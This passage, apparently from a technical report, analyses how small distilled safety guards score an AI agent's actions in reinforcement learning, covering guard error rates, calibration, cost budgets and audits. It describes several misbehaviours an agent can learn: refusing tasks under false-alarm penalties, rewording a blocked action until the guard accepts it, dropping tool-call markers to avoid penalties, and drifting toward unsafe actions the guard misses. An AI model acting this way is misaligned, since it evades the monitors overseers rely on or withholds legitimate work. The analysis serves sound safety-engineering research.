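| False alarm rate | 4% | 2% |
| Accuracy of a guard that passes everything | 58% | 83% |

PolicyGuard-4B's accuracy rose while its miss rate nearly doubled. Accuracy is less informative when violations are rare. Only about 17% of the calls in PolicyGym break a rule, so a guard can miss many violations and still score well.

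The rules in PolicyGym are harder to check than those in the original benchmark. Every violation uses an allowed tool, and the breach lies in a detail such as an amount, a date or a record's owner. PolicyGuard-4B had learned from rules such as not clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step. The guard let through a third of the violating runs whether it judged each call or the complete list of calls, so the input format was not the problem.

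Guards face another change of domain when an agent operates a computer by clicking and typing. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, asked people to label 324 proposed actions of this kind as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, and tested four guards, all large models with a prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its underlying model, one of these guards, DeAction, had reached 84% accuracy on its developers' own benchmark, but it scored 58% on OSGuard and recognized only 21% of the unsafe actions.

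The best of the four, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right on 79.9% of the actions and on every action from ordinary tasks. The hard cases came from tasks where the researchers had changed the computer's contents to make a shortcut dangerous. For example, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser also holds other history that should stay. Deleting everything is quicker and looks like progress. No guard was right on more than 57% of 58 actions from such tasks.

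Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also let the Gemini guard supervise an agent on 45 of these tasks. The agent finished 17 tasks unsafely without the guard and 15 with it. The guard steered one unsafe run to a safe finish and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe. A test on recorded actions would not have shown that the effect was this small.

### When violations are rare

Guard benchmarks often have about as many unsafe examples as safe ones, but in the office agent's training, perhaps 2% of actions break a rule. The table applies two pairs of published error rates to 10,000 such actions, of which 200 are unsafe. The first pair is StepGuard's after the Balance-GRPO stage of its training, and the second is TS-Guard's from a separate analysis by Zheng and colleagues. The two pairs may come from different mixes of tests, so the table compares error rates rather than guards.

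| | False alarms 21.6%, misses 13.6% | False alarms 5.6%, misses 25.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions flagged | 2,117 | 549 |
| Unsafe actions flagged | 173 | 149 |
| Unsafe actions missed | 27 | 51 |
| Share of all actions flagged | 22.9% | 7.0% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 7.5% | 21% |
| Safe nine-action runs with at least one false flag | 89% | 40% |

The share of all actions flagged is:

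flagged = (share safe) · (false alarm rate) + (share unsafe) · (1 − miss rate)

The first guard flags 0.98 × 0.216 + 0.02 × 0.864 = 0.229 of all actions. More than nine in ten of those flags are on safe actions, even though the guard catches most violations. At the same miss rate, the false alarm rate would have to drop to 1.8% for half of the flags to be correct.

The last row of the table assumes that errors are independent, so a safe run has a 0.784⁹ = 0.11 probability of getting no false flags. Real errors cluster, because a guard that wrongly flags one kind of email will flag it every time. In the extreme case, the first guard would flag every action in 21.6% of the safe runs and none in the others. Real guards usually fall between these two cases. In the PolicyGym tests, Shang and colleagues' guard flagged 5.3% of compliant calls, and the runs averaged 3.3 calls. Independent errors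 would have put a false flag in about one compliant run in six, but the actual figure was one in eight.

False alarms affect long runs most. Shang and colleagues also tested their guard on VIOLA, a set of recorded runs by groups of agents, with about 15 calls per run. It blocked at least one call in 12 of the 18 compliant runs. If errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 7% per call would produce that result.

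These figures probably overstate the false alarms on everyday work, because a benchmark's safe actions are chosen to be difficult. StepGuard's 307 false alarms were mainly on harmless uses of sensitive tools, cases where the agent had met something suspicious and handled it properly (79), and work that was merely clumsy (64). Most of the office agent's actions are searches and edits that hardly resemble these. A developer whose training tasks contain planted attacks can expect rates closer to the benchmark's.

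Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the size of the difference. It has a mode in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarizes the company's results, the full system raised a false alarm on 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of the same mode on 128 scenarios, such as cleaning up branches and restarting services, with a false alarm rate of 19.8% and a miss rate of 81%.

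Both sets of numbers are correct, but the office agent's developer couldn't use either to predict how the guard would perform. Even the 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate for such cases could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. StepGuard's Hugging Face page advises users to evaluate the guard on their own tools and workflows.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

A guard that outputs a probability can make a further kind of error. It is *calibrated* if 70% of the actions to which it gives a 0.7 probability of being unsafe really are unsafe. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The tester sorts the actions into bins by the guard's probability, often ten of equal width, and computes:

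ECE = sum over bins of (share of actions in the bin) · |average probability − share actually unsafe|

An accurate guard can still be poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested chat guards and found that its own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), 0.0875. Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate guards, but its probabilities were much less reliable. The paper also counts wrong answers given with more than 90% confidence, which ECE can obscure because it is an average.

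Rare violations distort calibration in a predictable way. StepGuard's training data contained 3,500 safe and 3,500 unsafe examples. A guard that is calibrated on such an even mix will overstate the risk where only 2% of actions are unsafe. The correction works on odds, the probability of "unsafe" divided by the probability of "safe":

corrected odds = guard's odds · (0.02 / 0.98)

An output of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19, which the formula corrects to 0.39, or a probability of 28%. An output of 0.99 becomes 67%, and 0.5 becomes 2%. The formula assumes that the safe and unsafe examples in training resemble the real ones, so the developer still has to check the corrected values against labelled actions from the agent.

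The ECE can be low even when the high outputs, which matter most, are badly calibrated. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 actions get an output near 0.95 and only 28% of them are unsafe. If the probabilities for the other 9,800 are exact, the ECE is 0.02 × 0.67 = 0.013, far below LLaDA-Guard's. But a penalty proportional to the output would be more than three times too high on those 200 actions. Calibration therefore needs a separate check for actions with high outputs.

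A perfectly calibrated guard isn't necessarily useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated by always giving the average. A guard that gave every office action the average, 0.02, would have an ECE of zero but could not tell a leak from a mailbox search. *ProbGuard* reports both the ECE and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the target. With yes-or-no labels, the constant guard would score 0.0196 and a perfect guard 0. A more direct check is to compare the miss rates of two guards at the same false alarm rate.

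### A test protocol

The following procedure measures a guard on the agent it will score, before any of its labels enter training.

1. Draw a random sample of 1,000 actions from the agent's own attempts at its training tasks, and have people label them. At 2% unsafe, 980 will be safe, which fixes a false alarm rate of around 20% to within about 2.6 percentage points. Reviewers should see only what the guard sees and should not know its verdict or the judge's. They should also be able to answer "can't tell".
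2. Collect violations separately, because the random sample will contain only about 20. Measuring a miss rate near 14% to within five points takes about 180 unsafe actions, or 9,000 random ones. A large judge can screen 9,000 actions for about $190 at 2.1 cents each, and people then check the ones it flags. Planted violations should supplement these, since the screening cannot find what the judge overlooks.
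3. Keep whole tasks together. If actions from one scenario appear in both training and test data, the guard can profit from memory. Wen and colleagues split their data by the original run for this reason. To calculate margins of error, Shang and colleagues resampled whole scenarios, because errors within one scenario tend to go together.
4. Fix the threshold on other data before looking at the results. The guard that Shang and colleagues trained lets a developer choose how serious a verdict must be to block an action. Under the lenient setting, 8.2% of the violating runs got through and the guard blocked 7.5% of the compliant ones. Under the strict setting, the figures were 3.0% and 12.5%. Answers that a program cannot read should count as whatever the trainer will do with them.
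5. Report the false alarm rate for each tool and the miss rate for each rule. If one action in nine is a message and the guard never flags anything else by mistake, an overall false alarm rate of 5.6% means that it flags half of all harmless messages.
6. Report the share of safe runs with at least one false flag, and the calibration among actions with high outputs.
7. Run the judge on the same actions with its usual prompt, and give its accuracy beside the guard's accuracy and their agreement.

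A developer should reject a guard whose false alarm rate on the agent's own safe actions is higher than the share of actions that are really unsafe, because most of the violations counted in training would then be false alarms. A high miss rate on any single rule whose breach would do serious harm should also rule a guard out, even if its average across rules is good. The test needs enough violations of each such rule to show this, because a guard that misses none of 60 may still have a true miss rate of up to 5%. A developer should also reject a guard that flags most harmless uses of a tool the agent needs, or one that beats the alternatives only on data from the generator that produced its training data.

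Comparing the guard's errors with the judge's labels shows how to fix each one. When the guard is wrong and the judge is right, the guard needs more examples of that kind or a larger base model. When both are wrong, more training on the same labels will reinforce the error, so the developer has to change the judge's rules or prompt and relabel those actions.

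## Turning guard scores into a training cost

A guard's verdict affects the agent only after the trainer turns it into a number and weighs it against the reward. What the agent learns depends on whether the developer makes that number a probability or a yes/no label, how they add it up over a run, how much weight they give it, and whether they let a flagged action take place.

### Probabilities and yes/no labels

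Suppose the guard gives the office agent's seventh call, which leaks the salaries, a 0.95 probability of being unsafe, and gives each of the other eight calls 0.05. With yes/no costs and a threshold of 0.5, the run's total cost is 1, all from the seventh call. If the probabilities are used as the costs, the total is 0.95 + 8 × 0.05 = 1.35, and the harmless calls account for 0.40 of that.

A yes/no cost is zero for most harmless actions, but it changes only when the guard's probability crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, rewriting a message so that the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the cost unchanged, while lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49 removes the cost entirely. If the guard flags one action in each of a group's eight attempts, the costs are identical and GRPO learns nothing from them, whereas probabilities would still rank the attempts. In Lee and colleagues' single-turn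 chat experiments, harm that the judge did not flag also grew in one of the two models when the reward was yes/no.

Probabilities are the better choice only if they match how often the agent's own actions are unsafe, so the trainer should first apply the odds correction for rare violations. If the corrected probabilities are accurate, the average penalty in a batch equals the true share of unsafe actions, and most of the false alarm problem described below disappears. Part of it returns as the agent improves, because a guard calibrated when 2% of actions were unsafe will still penalize an agent that no longer breaks any rule.

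A budget also needs a score with a fixed zero. The cost model in Safe RLHF learned largely from comparisons, in which one of two answers had to count as more harmful even when both were harmless. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives an example in which a user asks how a character in a book could pick a lock, and an assistant replies that this takes a lockpick and suggests a locksmith. The comparison-trained model gave this answer a harm score of 0.80, while a classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels gave it 0.05.

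### Adding up the costs of a run

The trainer can sum the costs of a run's actions, average them, or assign the run a single cost if the guard flags any of its actions. The table shows the expected cost under each rule for a guard that flags 21.6% of safe actions and misses 13.6% of unsafe ones, which are StepGuard's error rates after Balance-GRPO. The last column assumes that the guard's errors are independent.

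| | Sum | Average | 1 if the guard flags any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe run of 9 actions | 1.94 | 0.216 | 0.89 |
| Safe run of 30 actions | 6.48 | 0.216 | 0.999 |
| Extra cost of one leak, 9 actions | 0.65 | 0.072 | 0.09 |
| Extra cost of one leak, 30 actions | 0.65 | 0.022 | 0.0006 |

A leak adds the same amount to the sum in any run, but the sum also grows with the length of the task. Three extra harmless actions add 3 × 0.216 ≈ 0.65, as much as the leak. An agent trained to minimize the sum learns to take fewer steps, and it could easily drop the step of checking the totals.

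Averaging the guard scores over a run keeps the training cost from rising just because the run is longer, but it makes each violation add less to that cost in a long run. It also rewards the agent for adding unnecessary actions. If the guard almost never flags a mailbox search, the agent can lower its training cost by searching the mailbox a few more times.

If each run can be penalized only once, the agent has no reason to avoid further violations after the first flag. In long runs, a false alarm has nearly always triggered the penalty already, so a real leak changes almost nothing. Judging the finished trajectory also gives one penalty per run, but a guard that reads the whole run at once doesn't accumulate errors action by action.

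The robot-arm cost in *SafeDojo* is the mean score of the 16 riskiest steps. Harmless steps can't dilute it, and it grows only slowly with the length of the run.

When the cost is applied to each action, the trainer has to limit the total reward an attempt can collect. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) gave a search agent a small reward for each safe query and a penalty for each unsafe one, discounted later queries, and capped the number that count. Without such limits, an agent could raise its score by searching more often than the question requires.

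### A fixed penalty or a budget

A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount for every flag throughout training. At 0.1 per flag, a safe nine-action run of the office agent loses an average of 0.19 points to false alarms. The developer chooses the penalty weight, and the guard's errors cannot change it.

False alarms do change a multiplier. Suppose the developer allows violations in 5% of actions. An agent that never breaks a rule still has a measured violation rate of 21.6%, so it appears to exceed the limit by 0.166 in every update. If 2% of its actions were unsafe, the measured rate would be about 23%. With *SafeDojo*'s step size of 0.05, the multiplier rises by 0.0083 per update and reaches 3.3 after 400 updates. With a step size ten times larger, which Han used for a chat model, it reaches Han's cap of 10 after 121 updates.

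Since the agent is already safe, it can lower its measured cost only by acting less or differently, and refusing the task brings that cost to zero. Suppose a completed task is worth 1 point and the trainer sums the flags. An attempt with 1.94 expected false flags is then worth less than a refusal once the multiplier on the cost passes 0.51, which takes seven updates with a budget of 0.45 flags per nine-action attempt. If the trainer averages the flags over the actions instead, the threshold is 4.6 and the multiplier takes 558 updates to reach it. GRPO's normalization changes the number of updates, but training still pushes the agent toward refusal.

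Constrained training normally assumes Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to stay strictly under the budget (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*). Here the condition holds only because the agent can refuse tasks. Within the budget, it can carry out at most 0.45 / 1.94 = 23% of its tasks and must refuse the rest. If it cannot refuse, no policy that acts normally meets the budget, and the multiplier rises without limit.

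There are ways to contain this. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the multiplier with a fixed weight that applies only while the average cost exceeds the budget:

score = R − λ · max(0, C − d)

By its theorem, the best policy under this score exceeds the cost budget by at most ε if λ is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. For a maximum reward of 1 and an excess of at most 0.05, λ must be at least 20, but the developers used a moderate fixed value. With the 21.6% guard, the penalty would always apply but wouldn't increase.

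Girgis and colleagues make the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. This keeps the updates from growing, but if the cost weight keeps rising, the weight on the task reward falls almost to zero. None of these methods fixes the underlying problem, which is that the measurement includes false alarms.

### What the group average cancels

GRPO scores each attempt relative to the average of the attempts at the same task, so any cost they all share drops out. If each of the eight attempts at the office task has nine harmless actions, and the guard flags 21.6% of harmless actions regardless of type, each attempt gets 1.94 false flags on average. Subtracting the group's average removes that shared amount. The false flags still affect the multiplier, because the trainer computes it from the average cost.

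A constant error rate does weaken the penalty for real violations. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, modelled a scorer that errs at random and proved that its errors shrink the expected difference between good and bad answers by a factor of

1 − false alarm rate − miss rate

For this guard the factor is 0.648. The number of false flags in nine safe actions also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.2, about twice the difference that a leak makes. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, an attempt that leaks the salaries gets an expected cost advantage of about 0.5, compared with 2.65 under a perfect judge.

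More attempts can make up for a weak signal as long as it favours the right behaviour. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the direction of learning depends on the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. If the difference is positive, errors mainly slow training, but if it is negative, training reinforces the wrong behaviour. For the guard here, the difference is 0.864 − 0.216 = 0.648, well above zero.

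Random scoring errors reduced performance by different amounts in different experiments, all of them on mathematics rather than agents. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), accepting 10% of wrong answers lowered a small model's average score from 48.4 to 46.8. El Mansouri and colleagues found larger losses. A scorer that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones lowered a 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 74.3% to 69.4%. With error rates of 40% and 50%, accuracy fell to 48.4%.

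The subtraction stops working when the attempts differ in how often the guard wrongly flags them. Suppose the guard flags 60% of harmless messages and 17% of all other harmless actions, which still averages about 21.6% over a run with one message. Four of the eight attempts send the summary to the finance team, and four leave it in a shared folder that the team can read. Both routes follow the rules, but the average cost is 0.43 higher for the attempts with a message. That increase is two thirds of the extra cost of a leak, and it applies to half of the attempts, whereas a leak occurs in one in ten. The agent therefore learns to stop sending messages. If all eight attempts had sent exactly one message, the subtraction would have removed the increase.

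Real scoring errors depend on what the model produces. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight maths answers and found that an automatic checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a group. At that correlation, eight answers carry as much information about the error as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Some of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the question, which Xin did not separate out.

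*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compares how random and systematic errors in a checker affect training. Moderate random errors only delayed training. When the checker accepted a recognizable kind of wrong answer, the equivalent of a guard that systematically misses one kind of unsafe action, training stalled at a poor level or collapsed, depending on the kind of answer.

The developer can repair the office example by correcting each cost with the error rates for its tool:

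corrected cost = (flag − f) / (k − f)

The corrected cost of a message is (flag − f) / (k − f), where the flag is 1 or 0, f is the guard's false alarm rate for the tool, and k is its catch rate. If the guard flags 60% of harmless messages and 90% of harmful ones, a flagged message costs 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33 and an unflagged one costs −0.6 / 0.3 = −2. Harmless messages then cost 0 on average, and harmful ones cost 1. When costs are summed over a run, the same correction keeps false alarms from making longer runs cost more.

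El Mansouri and colleagues used this formula with a single pair of error rates and showed that it has no effect by itself in ordinary GRPO, because the normalization removes any shift and rescaling applied equally to every attempt. They had to correct the standard deviation too. Their full correction raised a small model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2% in a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Separate error rates for each tool still have an effect after normalization, because the shift differs between attempts. But they also make the cost noisier, so for a tool judged as badly as messages are here, it may be better to have the large judge score every call.

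### Normalizing reward and cost

Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem in trainers that subtract the weighted cost from the reward before normalizing. With three successes among eight attempts, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.48, so a success is worth 1 / 0.48 = 2.1 after normalization. Subtracting the guard's false flags first, with a multiplier of 1, raises the standard deviation to about 1.25. A success is then worth only 0.8, so the guard's noise has cut the weight of the task by more than half.

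Girgis and colleagues recommend normalizing reward and cost separately before combining them, as *SafeDojo* does. This gave steadier learning than combining them before normalizing when they tested both orders in a ten-by-ten grid. The agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low, with a budget of 1% for each kind of violation.

When the guard returns probabilities, separate normalization can exaggerate small differences in cost. Suppose eight attempts are all harmless, but seven cost 0.01 and one costs 0.03. The last one gets a cost advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had leaked the salary sheet and the other seven had not. The trainer should therefore set a minimum for the standard deviation of the cost, or subtract the group average from the cost without dividing by the standard deviation.

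### Whether a flagged action still runs

In a simulated mailbox, the trainer can let a flagged action run and penalize the agent afterwards. A false alarm then leads to a penalty, but the agent can still finish the task and earn the reward.

If the guard blocks the action, a false alarm can also make the agent fail the task. The agent has to find another way or give up, and training reinforces whatever works. Sometimes that is a safer route, and sometimes it is the same action in a wording that the guard allows. Blocking helps the agent find such a wording, because it can try several within one attempt.

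If the guard has to block actions during training because they have real effects, the trainer should penalize the agent for proposing a harmful action, whether or not the guard blocked it. If blocked actions carry no penalty, the agent has no reason to stop proposing them and will keep doing so after deployment, when there may be no guard.

An agent may also avoid the penalty by changing the form of its output. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a rule identified tool calls by their opening marker and penalized every call made in response to a malicious request. The agent tried to invoke the tools without the marker, so the developers trained a small classifier to recognize whether it had actually refused. *AgentDoG 1.5* addresses a related problem by leaving attempts with broken or truncated tool calls out of the update.

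### The AgentDoG training run

The fullest published test of a small guard in agent training is the reinforcement learning experiment in *AgentDoG 1.5*. The agent was Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter open model, working without written reasoning. It trained on 15,222 simulated tasks with 323 tools, using GSPO, a close relative of GRPO. The developers saved the agent every 50 updates and reported results for the best version.

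The AgentDoG guard gave each attempt a safety score S, and a program gave it a task score U. The reward was U for ordinary tasks and S for malicious requests. For tasks with an attacker's planted instructions, it was the weighted mix of S and U described earlier, in which unsafe success earns twice as much as safe failure.

Training used no budget or multiplier. The reward on ordinary tasks did not include the safety score, so the guard's false alarms could not make the agent timid on them. On a malicious request, a false alarm took away the whole reward for a proper refusal. Each ordinary task came in the same batch as its two attacked versions, or a nearby one, so the agent had to learn the difference between them.

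The developers also trained a copy of the agent with supervised learning before any reinforcement learning. They used 28,705 safe responses to risky situations, which the guard had selected from 32,787, and 50,000 ordinary tool-use examples. The table shows the results as percentages.

| Agent | Harm score, AgentHarm | Benign score, AgentHarm | Benign success, AgentDyn | Benign success, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentSecurityBench |
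|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.5 | 83.6 | 49.4 | 77.2 | 90.4 |
| Supervised training only | 20.3 | 83.3 | 6.1 | 42.5 | 23.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 28.5 | 64.9 | 19.4 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| Both | 18.0 | 84.2 | 22.8 | 53.0 | 46.8 |

Supervised training produced most of the drop in the harm score, lowering it to 20.3, and adding reinforcement learning lowered it to 18.0. Reinforcement learning mainly improved usefulness: success on benign tasks in AgentDyn, a test with changing environments and planted attacks, recovered from 6.1% to 22.8%, though this was still less than half the untrained agent's rate. However, attacks on AgentSecurityBench succeeded about twice as often after the combined training as after supervised training alone.

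The guard scored whole trajectories, and no version of the agent trained on a large judge's scores, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. The agent's drop in success on benign tasks could come from the guard's errors, the scoring of whole trajectories, the reward formula or the practice tasks.

The supervised stage has a cleaner comparison. Training on the safety examples gave a harm score of 31.9 without the guard's selection and 20.3 with it, at about the same success on benign tasks. So the guard's verdicts improved the agent when they were used only to choose which examples to keep, a use that gives the agent no chance to adapt to the guard.

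### The nearest runs with a charge on each action

No published training run appears to penalize an agent for each action using a guard distilled from a large judge. *SafeSearch* (Zhan et al.) comes closest. It trained search agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary questions and harmful requests. A safe final answer to a harmful request earned 1 to 4 points for helpfulness, and an unsafe one received a penalty. A language model also labelled every search query, and the trainer applied the resulting reward or penalty to the token that ended the query. The 7-billion-parameter agent gave over 90% fewer harmful answers on three test sets and answered ordinary questions about as well as an agent trained only for accuracy. Runs without the query score suggest that it improved both safety and accuracy. But the judge was GPT-OSS-20B with a prompt, not a distilled guard, and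 a search query is much simpler to judge than a call that sends a file.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) uses a frozen copy of the agent's original model to score each query with little compute. The penalty is larger the more the copy's internal activations at the start of a search resemble those for harmful queries. Training with this penalty restored the original model's safety with little loss on ordinary questions. It worked even when all the training questions were harmless, because about one in ten harmless queries fell on the harmful side of the boundary between harmful and harmless activations.

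| Run | Source of the score | What the score applies to |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentDoG 1.5* | Small guard trained with GPT-5.4's explanations | Whole trajectory |
| Zhan and colleagues | Prompted 20-billion-parameter model | Each search query |
| *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* | Activations of a frozen model | Each search query |
| *SafeDojo* | Small network trained on simulated collisions | Each step, combined into one cost per trajectory |
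| *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* | Written rules and a small refusal classifier | The agent's output |

Other safety training for agents scores only the outcome. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), for example, uses GRPO with a reward for the whole trajectory. A developer who applies a distilled cost to every action should therefore do a short comparison run in which the large judge scores the same kind of attempts.

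### Sending uncertain cases to the large judge

A limited number of large-judge calls improves individual labels most when used on the actions that the guard is likely to get wrong. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Their fast model, built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compares two chat answers, predicts which one people would prefer, and outputs an uncertainty. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons before it answers.

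The uncertainty measures how far a pair lies from the fast model's training data, not simply how close its probability is to one half. Xu and colleagues argue that a stronger judge can help with unfamiliar cases but not with cases on which people disagree. For the office agent, a call to a newly added payroll tool would go to the judge, but a borderline email of a familiar kind might not.

The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of 11,943 pairs, when the judge received the uncertain pairs and when it received the same number of randomly selected pairs. The time is for routing by uncertainty.

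| Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 |

The gain carried over to training. A chat model trained with the fast model alone won 28.1% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests. Its win rate rose to 29.8% when the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs went to DeepSeek-R1, compared with 28.5% when about as many randomly chosen pairs did.

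Safety questions benefited least. On the safety pairs of RewardBench, a second test, routing 42.5% of all pairs by uncertainty gave 90.0% accuracy, while random routing gave 91.6%. There was little to gain because the fast model alone scored 89.4% on these pairs and the judge alone scored 91.1%. A developer should check on labelled actions that the judge is more accurate than the guard where the guard is uncertain. Routing by uncertainty also never sends the judge a violation that the guard confidently scores as safe.

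The judge can instead review only the actions that the guard flags. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of scoring errors in reinforcement learning, describes a maths system in which a small model rechecks each answer that a rule has rejected. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each update take 6% longer. In the example run, if 2% of the 921,600 actions were unsafe, the guard with the 21.6% false alarm rate would flag about 211,000. Having GPT-6.2 Astra check them would cost about $6,100, just under a third of the price of judging every action. If the judge wrongly confirmed one false flag in ten, the false alarm rate would fall to 2.2%, and a safe agent would fit within the 5% budget. The judge would not catch the unsafe actions that the guard missed, and it would add another miss each time it overturned a correct flag.

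### Correcting the measured cost with a random audit

The multiplier needs an average and not a verdict on every action. If the guard's error rates are known, the trainer can work back from the share of actions that the guard flags to the share that are really unsafe:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen (1978), and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) apply it to language-model judges. If the guard flags 22.9% of the office agent's actions, the corrected rate is (0.229 − 0.216) / (0.864 − 0.216) = 0.02. This 2% is below the 5% budget, so the multiplier would fall. Keeping the raw measurement and raising the budget to 0.216 + 0.648 × 0.05 = 0.248 has the same effect.

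The error rates come from an audit, in which the large judge or people relabel a random sample of the actions the guard scored. The corrected rate is very sensitive to these error rates. An audit of 1,000 actions measures a false alarm rate of 21.6% only to within about 2.6 points. Over that range, the corrected rate goes from 5.8%, which is over the budget, at a false alarm rate of 19.0% to −2.1%, which is impossible, at 24.2%. Estimating the corrected rate to within one point takes about 16,000 audited actions.

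*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports the same failure with real data. For one film catalogue, the audit contained only three examples of one of the two classes, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

With violations this rare, the audit measures the violation rate better than the corrected guard does. In a random sample of 1,000 actions, the judge would find about 20 violations, which gives a rate of 2% ± 0.9 points. That is more than four times as precise as using the same 1,000 labels to correct the guard. Even if the guard's error rates were known exactly, its flags on all 2,304 actions of one update would measure the true rate no better than 108 random verdicts from the judge. Collecting 108 verdicts for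 each of 400 updates would take 43,200 verdicts and cost about $1,450 with Astra. So with a guard like this one, the audit should set the multiplier, and the guard should only decide which actions carry the penalty.

If the guard had a false alarm rate of 1% and the same miss rate, its corrected flags on one update would be as informative as about 1,250 random verdicts. The trainer can also combine the guard's flags with the audit by starting from the rate in the audit and adding a fraction of the difference between the guard's flag rate on all actions and its flag rate on the audited ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes this method, which picks the fraction that gives the lowest variance. It would reduce the variance by less than 5% for the guard with a 21.6% false alarm rate, and by about half for the guard with a 1% rate.

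The audit has to sample actions at random. Estimating the violation rate from the actions that the guard sent to the judge because its score was uncertain would overstate the rate, since those actions are a biased sample. Where possible, the audit should also sample at most one action from each attempt, because errors within an attempt tend to be correlated.

Correcting the average cost does not correct the costs assigned to individual actions. If the guard flags 60% of harmless messages, the multiplier may settle at the right value while the agent still learns to avoid sending messages. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found a similar pattern in training on programming tasks with faulty tests. The overall result stayed within the preset margin, but nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that a simple analysis could have identified beforehand.

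The formula also fails for a guard that never flags a certain kind of violation, because a flag rate of zero gives a true rate of zero or less, whatever the catch rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions in conversation, a judge flagged nothing in a set where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

An audit misses the judge's own mistakes unless people label part of the sample. Error rates that the developer measured once hold only while the agent's behaviour stays the same. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one correction based on error rates failed, even with the true rates, when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes.

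A developer with $5,000 for large-judge calls in the example run could spend $1,450 on the audit, since an error in the multiplier affects every update. The other $3,550 would pay to check just over half of the guard's flags, starting with the tools where the audit finds the most false alarms.

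## Checking whether the guard still works as the agent changes

A test before the agent's training measures the guard on the actions the agent takes at that point. Each update changes the agent, and the guard begins to score actions unlike those in the test. Its error rates can therefore change during training even though the guard stays the same. This change, called *drift*, has two causes.

### New situations and selected mistakes

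The agent may reach situations that were not in the guard's training data. Suppose the office agent learns to finish tasks by writing short scripts instead of calling the file tools one at a time. The mailbox and files haven't changed, but the guard was trained on runs without scripts, so it may flag harmless scripts or pass harmful ones. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. The policy can move to actions that the recordings barely cover, even though the environment hasn't changed.

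Guards often perform poorly on unfamiliar runs. *DRAFT* (2026) fine-tuned a safety judge on AuraGen's data and tested it on ASSEBench, which has different tools and attacks. The judge gave nearly every run the same verdict, while a version trained with latent reasoning stayed usable. In the first *AgentDoG* paper, ShieldGemma, a guard built for chat, caught fewer than 10% of the unsafe agent runs.

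Training can also make the agent take more of the unsafe actions that the guard misses. Penalties make flagged actions rarer, but an unsafe action that the guard misses gets no penalty. If that action helps finish the task, the attempt containing it scores above the group average, and GRPO makes the action more likely. This can happen without any planning by the agent, as long as it occasionally takes such an action.

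The agent's drift into new situations can increase either kind of error, and it would happen even if the guard's scores didn't affect training. Selection happens only when the scores affect training, and it always favors actions that the guard passes, whether or not they are safe.

Selection can raise the overall miss rate without making the guard worse at anything. Suppose the guard always misses 5% of the leaks in which the office agent attaches the salary sheet, and 50% of those in which the agent retypes the salaries into a message. The table shows the number of leaks in 10,000 actions at the start of training and later in two possible runs.

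| | Start | Later, run A | Later, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks with the sheet attached | 160 | 40 | 20 |
| Leaks with the salaries retyped | 40 | 30 | 80 |
| Leaks that the guard flags | 172 | 53 | 59 |
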